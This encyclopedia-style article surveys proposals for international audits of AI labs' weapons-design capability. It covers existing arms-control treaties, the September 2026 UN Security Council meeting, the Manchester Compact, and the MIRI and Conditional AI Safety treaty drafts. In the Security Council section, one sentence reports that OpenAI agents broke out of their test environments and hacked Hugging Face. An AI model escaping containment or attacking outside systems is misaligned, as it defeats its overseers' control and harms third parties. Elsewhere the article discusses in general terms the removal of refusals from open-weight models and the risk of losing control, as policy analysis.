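# International treaty proposals to audit AI laboratories for weapons-design capability

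## What the proposals would check, and what existing treaties leave out

Proposals for an international audit of AI laboratories would let an outside body check whether the most capable AI systems could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Researchers, AI companies and officials have put forward versions of the idea since 2023, but no such body exists. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbid these weapons or their spread, along with some related activity. None of the three treaties gives anyone a right to examine an AI model or the company that trains it.

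In an audit, someone other than the developer checks a model, its protections and the developer's records against a stated standard. An inspection is a visit to a site by people with a legal right to see premises, equipment, records or staff. Verification is any means by which one party to an agreement gains confidence that another is keeping it, including audits, inspections, satellite pictures and exchanges of data.

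### What the three treaties prohibit

The BWC came into force in 1975 and has 189 parties, by the count in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). In Article I, as quoted on the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment for delivering those agents. Members also promise not to help anyone else acquire such weapons, and to take the measures needed to prevent them at home. The BWC has no inspectors, but a member that suspects another of a violation can consult it or ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

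Members of the CWC may never develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. They also may not help anyone "in any way" to do what the treaty forbids, according to *Article I General Obligations* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. This treaty does have inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and visit chemical plants.

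The NPT counts a state as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These states must not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states make them. All other members promise not to make or receive nuclear weapons, and they must accept checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Under the treaty text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, safeguards apply to "source or special fissionable material". In practice this means mainly uranium and plutonium, and an AI model contains neither. The United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based, are both nuclear-weapon states, so the treaty does not require them to accept safeguards even on their nuclear material.

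The OPCW probably comes closest to having the right expertise, but even its powers do not extend to AI companies. In March 2026, a working group of its scientific advisers warned that AI tools could reduce the time and skill needed to design toxic chemicals (OPCW, 2026). The group recommended keeping an up-to-date list of the firms that sell such tools and making them aware of the convention. It also wanted a list of warning signs that national authorities could use to recognise misuse. These measures depend on goodwill. As Sofi (2026) points out in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, the OPCW cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its test results for outside review. It also cannot require the company to consult it before releasing a new model.

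### The general-purpose criterion

The two conventions on biological and chemical weapons ban any agent held for a hostile purpose, whether or not it appears on a list. This rule is known as the general-purpose criterion. A waterworks may keep tonnes of chlorine, for example, but the same chlorine becomes a chemical weapon once somebody intends to poison people with it. The CWC's lists, called schedules, identify the chemicals that inspectors monitor. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a chemical missing from the schedules is still a weapon if its holder intends it as one. Quantity also matters, since a holder with a peaceful purpose should have only as much as that purpose needs.

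The drafters wanted a rule that would still apply as science advanced, and it seems to cover weapons designed with AI. Article I of the BWC covers agents "whatever their origin or method of production". In 2006 the members reaffirmed that it applies to all scientific and technological developments in the life sciences and other relevant fields, in a declaration reprinted in the United Nations' *Proposals made to the Committee of the Whole* (2011). *The INTENT Framework* (2025), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), concludes that AI-designed pathogens fall under the BWC because the treaty applies according to purpose, whatever the technology. The Cambridge researcher Lalitha Sundaram takes the same view of both conventions, calling the use of AI "immaterial" to whether they apply (Sundaram, in *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats*).

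The BWC bans agents, toxins, and equipment designed to use them for hostile purposes. The CWC, in the definitions that the OPCW publishes, bans toxic chemicals, munitions, and equipment "specifically designed" for use with those munitions. A general-purpose AI model fits none of these descriptions. It is a large file of numbers that can help someone study chemistry, prepare a tax return or, if its protections fail, develop a weapon. Until a user types a request, there is very little evidence of intended purpose to test, and the request then shows only the user's purpose.

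A lawyer could still argue that the existing treaties cover an AI model. If a government trained one specially to design pathogens for its army, that would look a lot like developing biological weapons, and the model would be evidence. The bans on assistance are also broad. Under the 2006 declaration's interpretation, the BWC's ban covers assistance to any recipient, including sub-national groups. But it is harder to argue that a company "assists" a poisoner when it sells a general tool and tries to block misuse. The duty to prevent is probably a better basis for the argument. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a multinational scientific review, notes that members of both conventions must prevent the development and use of these weapons. That duty could be read as requiring governments to make AI companies guard against misuse. But each government chooses how to meet it. If the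 US government decided that a company's voluntary policy was enough, no other party could send inspectors to check.

### How developers make a frontier model, and where an outsider could look

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Some writers instead use the term for any model above a fixed level of danger, and the choice of definition affects how much there is to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that verification will be much easier if only the most capable systems are of concern. A definition based on a fixed level of danger covers more developers every year, as the cost of reaching that level falls.

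The developer first collects text, code, images and scientific material, and decides what to leave out. An outsider could check the filtering records to see, for instance, whether the developer removed hazardous biological data. The developer then trains the model by running thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to adjust its weights, which are billions of numbers. The calculation this takes, called compute, leaves traces that a company cannot easily hide, such as chip purchases and electricity bills, as well as logs that it could more easily alter. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse some requests.

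A model's weights are the finished product, so anyone who copies the file that holds them has the model. An outsider would therefore want to know who can access that file and how well the company protects it.

Before releasing a model, the developer runs capability evaluations, which in this context test how far the model could help someone make a weapon. Timing matters because an evaluator who sees only the finished product may mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge, when an earlier version without the refusals would have answered.

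Most leading companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. They use refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring, together called misuse protections, to keep customers from getting dangerous help. Outsiders can test these protections, and the company can fix what fails. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, so users can remove its protections, and there is no later point at which misuse can be blocked. Users can also undo careful filtering of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions models whose developers had left out dangerous viral sequences, but which other people later trained on those sequences, in these cases for beneficial purposes. The problem is worst with biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological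 parts. These tools are often open-weight and need less compute.

### Four things an audit could examine

Audits could examine the inputs to a model, its capabilities, its protections against misuse, or the company's conduct. A good result on one provides little evidence about the other three.

Inputs are the chips and the training runs. Treaty drafters favor them because they are physical and countable, and because a few firms dominate the supply of advanced chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals made since 2023 and finds that most would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, with thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. This ten-thousand-fold range suggests that nobody derived the thresholds from a measurement of danger. Models trained with more compute do tend to be more capable, so a compute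 threshold is a reasonable first filter. But it cannot show whether a given model can provide useful information about weapons, and a small design tool may fall below it.

Capabilities are closer to the actual worry. The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much more a person can achieve with the AI system than with other available resources. Scholefield and colleagues report an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model that fails a test of dangerous knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, because answering biology questions is very different from guiding a novice through laboratory work. Righetti proposes trials that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts can do the work. Other writers would require the developer to show that its model is safe.

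Checking the protections is a separate test of whether a user can extract what the model knows. A very capable model with strong protections may be less dangerous to the public than a weaker model with none. The test result holds only while the weights stay private and the company keeps the protections on, so it goes out of date quickly.

The remaining subject for an audit is conduct, meaning whether the company did what it said it would, including reporting bad test results along with good ones, securing the model weights, and following its own rules on when to release. An auditor needs a fixed standard for this, and a company's own policy is a poor one because the company can rewrite it. Sofi gives the example of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which had promised to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before its models reached a set level of capability.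 In February 2026 it replaced the promise with non-binding goals, arguing that one company's commitments do not work unless its competitors make equivalent ones. An auditor working from the company's policy would have had to stop checking for the pause.

### States, terrorist groups and lone actors

A lone actor has to use AI models that are on the market or free to download. Auditing capabilities and protections at the companies that sell models therefore directly addresses this threat, and the companies have their own reasons to cooperate. The size of the danger is disputed. Sundaram doubts that written instructions from a model whose refusals have been bypassed would be enough to make a usable biological weapon, because the work requires hands-on skill and repeated physical testing. Sundaram adds that laboratory automation and AI-assisted training might weaken that barrier. The assessment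 draws partly on a March 2025 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and models have become far more capable since then.

A state weapons programme already has scientists and laboratories. It can train its own model, or take an open-weight one and remove the refusals, so a commercial chatbot's filters hardly matter to it. Other governments would want to know whether the state has undeclared chips, a hidden training run, or a special version of a company's model in military hands. An audit for this purpose has to assume that the host may lie. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls for verification and enforcement that make cheating many times harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. The fear of cheating has a historical basis. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil,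 Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the BWC, and that the world learned of it from defectors.

Terrorist groups fall somewhere between, with more money and perhaps some trained members, but no national laboratory. The three treaties bind only states, so they reach such groups through national law. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, reinforces this by obliging all states to prevent non-state actors from acquiring these weapons. *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation* (Smith, Brockmann and Bromley, 2026) describes the resolution as adding legal force to the BWC's non-proliferation duties.

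The same evaluation result can also indicate different amounts of uplift for different users. A model that brings a beginner up to the level of a competent technician helps a lone actor a great deal but a state programme hardly at all. A model that can solve problems that experts could not helps a state programme most, because a beginner could not carry out the solution.

### From an "IAEA for AI" to the proposals of 2026

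An OpenAI blog post made the idea widely known. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's co-founders, published it on 22 May 2023, as Quartz reported. *Governance of superintelligence* predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for projects to build AI systems more intelligent than people. Any effort above a certain level of capability or compute would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits. The proposal concerned superintelligence in general, and weapons design was at most one part of it.

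UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea three weeks later but cautioned that "only member states can create it", as MalaysiaNow (2023) reported. Arms-control specialists were less supportive. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, granted that safeguards give confidence about nuclear material but thought the model a poor fit for AI. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, objected that the two technologies are very different. One difference is that inspectors can weigh plutonium and seal the container, while anyone with access to a model's weights can copy them in an afternoon.

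By March 2024, the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* had predicted a patchwork of institutions rather than a single agency. Research then became more practical. Wasil and colleagues reviewed older agreements and concluded that inspection powers had been vital to the IAEA and the OPCW, and that the lack of them had undermined the BWC. In 2025, Scholefield and colleagues proposed a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would oversee audits and could order a pause in development. Two long technical studies that year, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined how one country could catch another breaking such rules.

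In 2026 the idea of a ban on AI-made biological weapons reached the UN Security Council, and researchers began to study how an AI agreement might end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* looks at the exit clauses of older treaties. A party can leave the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) or the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" require withdrawal. No party has ever left the BWC, but three months is long enough to complete a large AI training run.

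## The call for a ban on AI-made biological weapons at the UN Security Council

On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council to start with narrow international agreements on AI, such as a ban on using it to make biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention already prohibits making such weapons by any method, so it is not obvious what the ban would add. That would depend on its wording, its legal form and whether anyone could verify compliance.

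### The meeting of 23 September

France, which held the Council's rotating presidency that month, called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. The Council had already held formal meetings on AI, including those organised by Britain in July 2023 and the United States in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The 2026 meeting was the first to concentrate on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in the cyber, biological and chemical fields easier to obtain, which would bring AI within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. It helped France's argument that, in July, a group of OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test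 environments and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models.

Four people briefed the Council, including Amodei, who spoke by video. *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he described two main dangers: misuse, for example by bioterrorists, and models advancing beyond their developers' ability to control them. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), he wanted governments to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, including the ban. He also wanted them to build evaluation and verification systems, so that states could assess frontier models and check whether others were keeping their commitments. They would agree on global standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and would notify each other of AI incidents that matter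 for global security.

Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, a fast system for reporting incidents, and secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share warnings. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a shared definition of an AI incident and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI. Of these proposals, licensing would lead most directly to audits, since an authority can hardly license a model that nobody outside the company has examined. Altman's standards would specify what an auditor should measure but would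 not authorize anyone to carry out an audit.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, was more worried about a few companies and countries controlling the technology. He suggested making companies share full agent traces (step-by-step records of what an AI agent did), which would be useful to an auditor. But he also wanted wider use of open-source AI, which would put more models outside their developers' protections.

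According to press accounts of the speech, Amodei specified what the ban would prohibit and said that states should be able to verify commitments. The accounts include no draft text or legal form for the ban, no body to check compliance, and no penalty for breaking it. They also leave unclear whether the verification systems would apply to this ban or to a later, broader agreement. Amodei has been more definite about domestic law. In a June 2026 essay, described in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*, he called for mandatory third-party testing of models for several dangers, including biological weapons. Governments could then block a model that presented unacceptable risks. These audits would be national and would not by themselves let other countries see the results.

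### How governments answered

In the Associated Press and Xinhua reports, governments mostly argued about whether AI should have international rules at all. None of their reported responses addressed the biological weapons ban.

The United States opposed new international controls on AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to create a new global governance structure (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). He also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States could accept a promise not to make weapons with AI without contradicting him, because the promise would not slow development or create a governing body. An international inspectorate would be much harder to reconcile with his speech. Together,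 the call for a ban and the US position would allow a ban without inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) already provides.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for development and security to receive equal weight, according to Yicai's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), the Chinese business news report with the most detail on the speech. Fu wanted better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and a crackdown on terrorist groups, extremists and criminal gangs that misuse AI. He also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology and criticised exclusive blocs that force countries to pick a side. Two months later, he told the Council that the UN should be the main channel for governing technology and that governments should not overstretch the concept of national security, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies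 in responsible manner* (2026). China might therefore support action against terrorists but resist an audit system that looked like a way to deny Chinese companies access to technology.

Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide on its own controls and any dialogue should take place between governments and by consensus, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language Xinhua report (Shang and Tan, 2026). This position leaves little room for foreign auditors. It also excludes companies from the talks, although they own the models and records an auditor would need.

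Britain and France were much more favourable. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the company heads' warnings: "We cannot ignore them because they are right." Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and wanted countries to write common rules within the UN. Outside the chamber, Norway and Finland had launched an initiative that week for international control of AI. More than 20 countries joined it, including Germany and Canada, according to *Burnham*, a report by the Norwegian news agency NTB. The two countries with the leading AI companies matter most for an audit, but neither offered to open those companies to foreign inspectors.

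### What the ban would add to the BWC

In its simplest form, the proposed ban would cover only part of what Article I of the BWC already covers, and it could be harder to enforce. To show a breach of the BWC, an accuser needs evidence of a prohibited agent or piece of equipment and, usually, of a hostile purpose. Under a ban limited to AI-made weapons, the accuser would also have to show that somebody had used an AI system.

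A more careful text could cover the design stage more clearly than the BWC, which prohibits members from developing weapons but does not define "develop" or mention research in Article I. If a government trained a model for a secret weapons programme and used it to produce designs but never built any of them, lawyers could disagree about whether it had developed a weapon. A new agreement could settle the question by prohibiting training and design work done for hostile purposes.

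The agreement could also spell out what governments must do to prevent misuse, which the BWC leaves each member to decide. It might require each government to make AI developers test their models for biological uplift, maintain misuse protections and report serious failures. Those duties would be new, and an auditor could check them. They go well beyond a ban on making weapons and more closely resemble the testing standards in Amodei's speech.

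The ban's form would determine whom it binds. A treaty binds only the states that join, and a new treaty would gain little by reaching states outside the BWC, because there are so few. A political declaration is not legally binding. The Security Council could go further by imposing duties on every UN member under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, as it did with Resolution 1540. A similar resolution on AI would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France.

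None of these instruments would normally bind Anthropic or a terrorist directly, so governments would have to pass national laws. One more prohibition is also unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack. To stop the bioterrorists whom Amodei described, the ban would have to change what governments require of AI companies.

### Whether anyone could check it without audits

Auditors at Anthropic or OpenAI would not detect a state weapons programme that ran its own model on its own computers. Other governments would have to rely on intelligence and defectors, or get access to the state's laboratories and computing sites. Company audits would help mainly if the state were using a company's model, perhaps a special version supplied under contract.

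The company that runs a commercial model has much of the evidence about its private users, including records of their requests, the accounts its monitoring has flagged, and the action it took. Without an audit, foreign governments would know only what the company or its government chose to tell them. An auditor could test whether the company's protections work and whether it follows up on suspicious accounts.

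Even then, an auditor could seldom tell whether anyone had broken the ban. A model that helps vaccine researchers may also be able to help someone with a hostile purpose, but that alone would not put its developer in violation of a ban on making weapons. To find a violation, an auditor would have to examine individual users' requests and work out why they made them, which would raise serious privacy problems and still leave room for doubt. An auditor could much more easily verify that a company had tested its models and maintained its protections. An agreement that audits could enforce would therefore have to require companies to do both.

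The UN already has a mechanism for investigating suspected use of chemical and biological weapons, but it applies after an attack. In October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries asked the Secretary-General to review the mechanism, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik.

### The case for starting narrow

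The best argument for a narrow ban is that rival governments share an interest in it. An epidemic could spread to the attacker's own country and its allies, so even hostile states would have reason to stop terrorists from starting one. Fu's call for action against terrorist misuse of AI suggests that China shares some of this interest. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei did not expect attacks as soon as they became widely possible, but he thought the risk of a major attack was serious when "added up across millions of people and a few years of time".

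A ban on AI-made biological weapons targets an unusually clear wrong, since almost no government openly claims a right to biological weapons. Governments do disagree about how fast AI should develop and who should control it. Unlike a general AI treaty, a ban based on purpose does not need a threshold for which models count as dangerous. It also leaves companies free to build more capable models, which should make it easier for the United States to accept.

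A treaty might not need many parties. A few companies in the United States and China train most of the leading models, so an agreement between those two governments could cover a large part of the commercial market. This advantage shrinks as capable open-weight models spread.

Supporters can also hope that a small agreement would lead to larger ones. Governments that had agreed on the ban might develop shared tests to support it, then use those tests for other risks. The Biological Weapons Convention gives reason for doubt, since its clear prohibition has not led to inspections in half a century. Governments may sign the ban, which is the easy part, and go no further.

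### James Lewis's objections

James Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), had already criticised calls for international agreements on AI and biological weapons as premature, "an expression of emotion and concern rather than an effective policy proposal". He was writing in CEPA's online journal in response to an experiment in which US researchers had used AI to design new viruses that infect only bacteria.

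Lewis sets out conditions for an agreement. The parties must see the same threat, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and agree that it needs action. The national leaders of the major nuclear powers must be committed. There should be few participants, which makes the UN a poor place to start. Company executives should not take part as equals of states. Lewis also warns that China might negotiate mainly to slow the United States down. In talks on conventional weapons, he writes, China used to propose limits that covered American weapons but not its own.

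The Council meeting supports some of Lewis's account. Neither the United States nor China offered a binding commitment, and the United States plainly did not think the danger justified new international institutions. But some of his account now looks too pessimistic. Lewis wrote that China and Russia seemed unwilling to discuss AI's risks seriously with the United States, but by September 2026 the American and Chinese governments were discussing how to notify each other of AI incidents. His warning about participants also applies less to the Council, because the executives who briefed it had no vote, and the five states that can veto a resolution include China, Russia and the United States, whose leaders Lewis thinks must agree.

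Lewis considers two possible forms of agreement. The first is a political commitment by national leaders not to conduct research that uses AI to develop advanced biological weapons, which is close to Amodei's ban. His only stated objection is that leaders are unlikely to agree to it. The second would set performance thresholds, as the Missile Technology Control Regime does for the range and payload of missiles. Lewis thinks that nobody yet understands AI well enough to choose thresholds that would last. A ban on hostile use needs no thresholds until governments want audits, when auditors would have to know how much uplift is too much.

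Lewis and Amodei are closer on the law than their conclusions suggest. Lewis would amend existing non-proliferation agreements, and Amodei's ban could be added to the BWC. They differ more about urgency, where Lewis relies on the claim that biological weapons are "easy to create, but hard to use". He argues that they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI doesn't change the reasons against using them or the practical difficulties.

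Some of the history behind this claim is wrong. Lewis writes that nobody has used a biological weapon except "in a salad bar and a subway car". The salad bars were in Oregon, where members of a religious group made about 750 people ill in 1984. If the subway car refers to the 1995 Tokyo attack, the weapon was sarin, which is chemical. Lewis leaves out the Japanese army, which spread plague and other diseases among Chinese civilians during the Second World War, and the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. Biological attacks have still been rare, which fits his view that most governments and groups have good reasons to avoid them. But fear of infecting one's own side is a weak deterrent for someone who wants to kill indiscriminately, and Amodei's argument requires only a small number of such people.

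Researchers who doubt the danger also disagree about where the difficulty lies. Sundaram thinks the hard part is making a usable weapon, while Lewis thinks making one is easier than using it. Tests of whether AI helps people produce an agent are among the most useful if Sundaram is right, but they will reveal little about the overall risk if Lewis is. Lewis offers no evidence that AI cannot make these weapons easier to use, and auditors could not simply assume that it can't.

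On verification, Lewis points out that brewing equipment can also produce biological weapons, and that it is hard to check a site from a distance without consent. His example is a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that the United States bombed in 1998, after satellite images and soil samples seemed to implicate it. The suspicion concerned chemical weapons rather than biological ones. The case illustrates the weakness of remote evidence well, but it also supports on-site inspection, since inspectors inside the factory could have seen far more than a satellite could.

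### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain is trying another route, through the G20, a forum of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. In September 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. He wanted common principles and standards that would provide the necessary "transparency and access", as translated from B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026). Burnham presented Britain as an honest broker, with close ties to the United States and working relations with China.

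The UK Prime Minister's Office named the plan on 30 November in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026). Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use of AI. Biological weapons are not one of the four headings, but the independent checks bring the compact closer to an audit than a ban alone would be. Those checks could be done by anyone from a private firm that the developer hires and pays to a team of foreign officials with access to unreleased models.

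The G20 has some advantages over a treaty for governments that want to act soon. Its members can agree on principles without waiting for national parliaments to ratify them, and both the United States and China belong to it. But G20 declarations are not legally binding, and the group works by consensus. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump rejects global AI rules, so Britain may have to choose between a weak text that the United States can accept and a stronger one without US support. The stronger text could still set a standard for auditors, but it would not give them access to most of the leading American companies' records.

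Britain's own law may not provide that access either. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If he keeps to that order, Britain will ask other countries to accept independent checks before it has passed a dedicated law requiring AI companies to allow them.

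## Draft treaties that would create an AI inspectorate

Neither Dario Amodei's proposed ban nor Britain's Manchester Compact specifies who would inspect AI companies or what inspectors could demand to see. Two groups of researchers have proposed answers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles, with a commentary on each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, and want to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI, for decades if necessary. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by Scholefield and colleagues, is a short list of provisions that would let government AI safety institutes pause development.

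Neither proposal is mainly about weapons. The MIRI draft is mainly concerned with people losing control of AI, and mentions biological weapons as one of several dangers that humanity would probably survive. The proposal by Scholefield and colleagues covers loss of control and misuse, including the use of AI to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

Both proposals use compute to decide which models need attention, as did Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's 2023 draft treaty for a global compute cap. That draft set the threshold at only 10²¹ operations. A new international organisation would have handled monitoring, enforcement and research, and the parties would have met in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Later drafters kept a movable threshold but disagreed about where to set it and what should happen above it.

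### Who would run it

Article III of the MIRI agreement creates a coalition of states with an Executive Council and a staff of specialists, the Coalition Technical Body. The Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto what the technical body does. Other countries can join the coalition, but they get a seat on the Council only if the existing members agree.

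An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It proposed a more conventional structure, with a new agency and a fifteen-seat council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A simple majority could approve a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The later text requires consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. Scher and colleagues defend the smaller council on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI, and note that powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their interests. They are probably right, but their design removes the inspectors' independence in the two countries where inspections would be most useful.

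The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would have existing AI safety institutes, rather than a new agency, set the threshold and carry out the most sensitive tests. To work, the treaty would have to include the United States and China, and ideally it would cover military as well as civilian models. However, an institute may be able to get deep access only to models from its own country. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results, so China would have to rely on a US government body's tests of American models. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official institute, although other researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

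### Where the thresholds lie

The MIRI agreement bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need advance approval and may be monitored. Smaller runs need neither. The limit is lower, at 10²³, for further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect. The drafters added this lower limit because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025, and nobody can recall weights that are already public.

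The drafters deliberately set the main limit low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model they describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They would have preferred to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they used compute as a proxy.

Article V also requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI, to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. On the drafters' assumptions, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

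Scholefield and colleagues do not set a compute threshold for their own treaty. The institutes would choose it, decide how to count compute, and could add other measures. This postpones the most contentious number, and a government that wanted few audits would have good reason to argue for a high threshold.

### Access to sites, secrets and staff

Under Article IV of the MIRI agreement, a developer planning a run in the monitored range must first hand over its training code and data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must then approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. The parties also accept continuous checks at every declared cluster, and these may include cameras, power measurements and resident inspectors.

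For a challenge inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country can receive up to 20 such inspections a year, and both the host and the requesting country must approve the team.

The draft is less convincing on protecting secrets. Inspectors may not carry data out of a training site, and the technical body must protect confidential information. But Article X also requires the technical body to pass everything relevant to compliance, unfiltered, to the United States and China. A Californian company's training code could therefore reach the Chinese government. In the earlier version, the agency kept information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. Weapons findings make the problem worse, because a detailed account of how a model could help develop a weapon would be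 useful to a state seeking that weapon.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would keep more sensitive information within each country. Public bodies would run the tests that need access to a model's inner workings, and accredited private firms could audit a developer's security and management. The treaty also lists routine and challenge inspections among the ways to verify compliance, and suggests that an international institution might carry them out to reduce suspicion. It does not specify how quickly a host must admit inspectors, what they may see or who can refuse them, and it has no article on confidentiality.

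It has no whistleblower clause either. Scholefield and colleagues want companies to report incidents of harm and citizens to be able to do so, but an employee who knows about a concealed test result would have nothing to report until somebody got hurt. The MIRI agreement bans retaliation against whistleblowers, cancels any non-disclosure agreement that would stop them from speaking, and obliges the parties to offer them and their families asylum. These protections cover disclosures about breaches of the agreement and serious risks of human extinction, so they would apply to someone who revealed that a company had lied to inspectors but might not apply if the disclosure was that a chatbot gave dangerous help with chemistry.

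### What would follow a breach

A government accused of breaking the MIRI agreement has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. But the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself.

Article XII lets any party act alone on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. That party may sabotage the project, seize chips or bomb a data centre, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. These measures are supposed to be a last resort, after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council. But a dispute between the two founding members could deadlock the Council and then escalate to the threat of force with very few steps in between.

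The draft treaty allows force only against attempts to build superintelligence, so evidence that a model could help design a weapon would not justify it. But Article II presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits aims at superintelligence. A company that trained a drug-discovery model beyond those limits without permission would fall under that presumption, whatever its purpose.

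When an institute finds an unacceptable risk under the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, each government must enforce the pause on its own companies, but a government that fails to do so faces no penalty. The text also has no provision for models that companies have already released, which are probably the more urgent case for a weapons risk.

### What inspectors would learn about weapons

Inspectors under MIRI's draft treaty would spend most of their time checking things that reveal nothing about weapons, such as the location of chips and the number of operations. The advance report on a training run would be more useful because it includes all the training data, so a biologist on the inspection team could see whether the developer had left out hazardous material.

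Article XIII also allows the technical body to test models trained within the limits. According to the commentary, some of these tests would probably check for dangerous abilities in particular fields, but their formal purpose is to show whether the thresholds need changing. Governments may receive only a summary, although the technical body can share details if its director-general thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. A model that could help someone kill several thousand people might not meet that standard.

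The testing power also covers only new training. The most capable models that existed when the agreement began would stay in use, and Article XIII gives nobody a clear right to test them. They could still help with weapons about as much as before, and the inspectorate might never find out how much that is. The drafters note that companies already monitor users for attempts to make biological weapons, but they are unsure how thorough this monitoring is.

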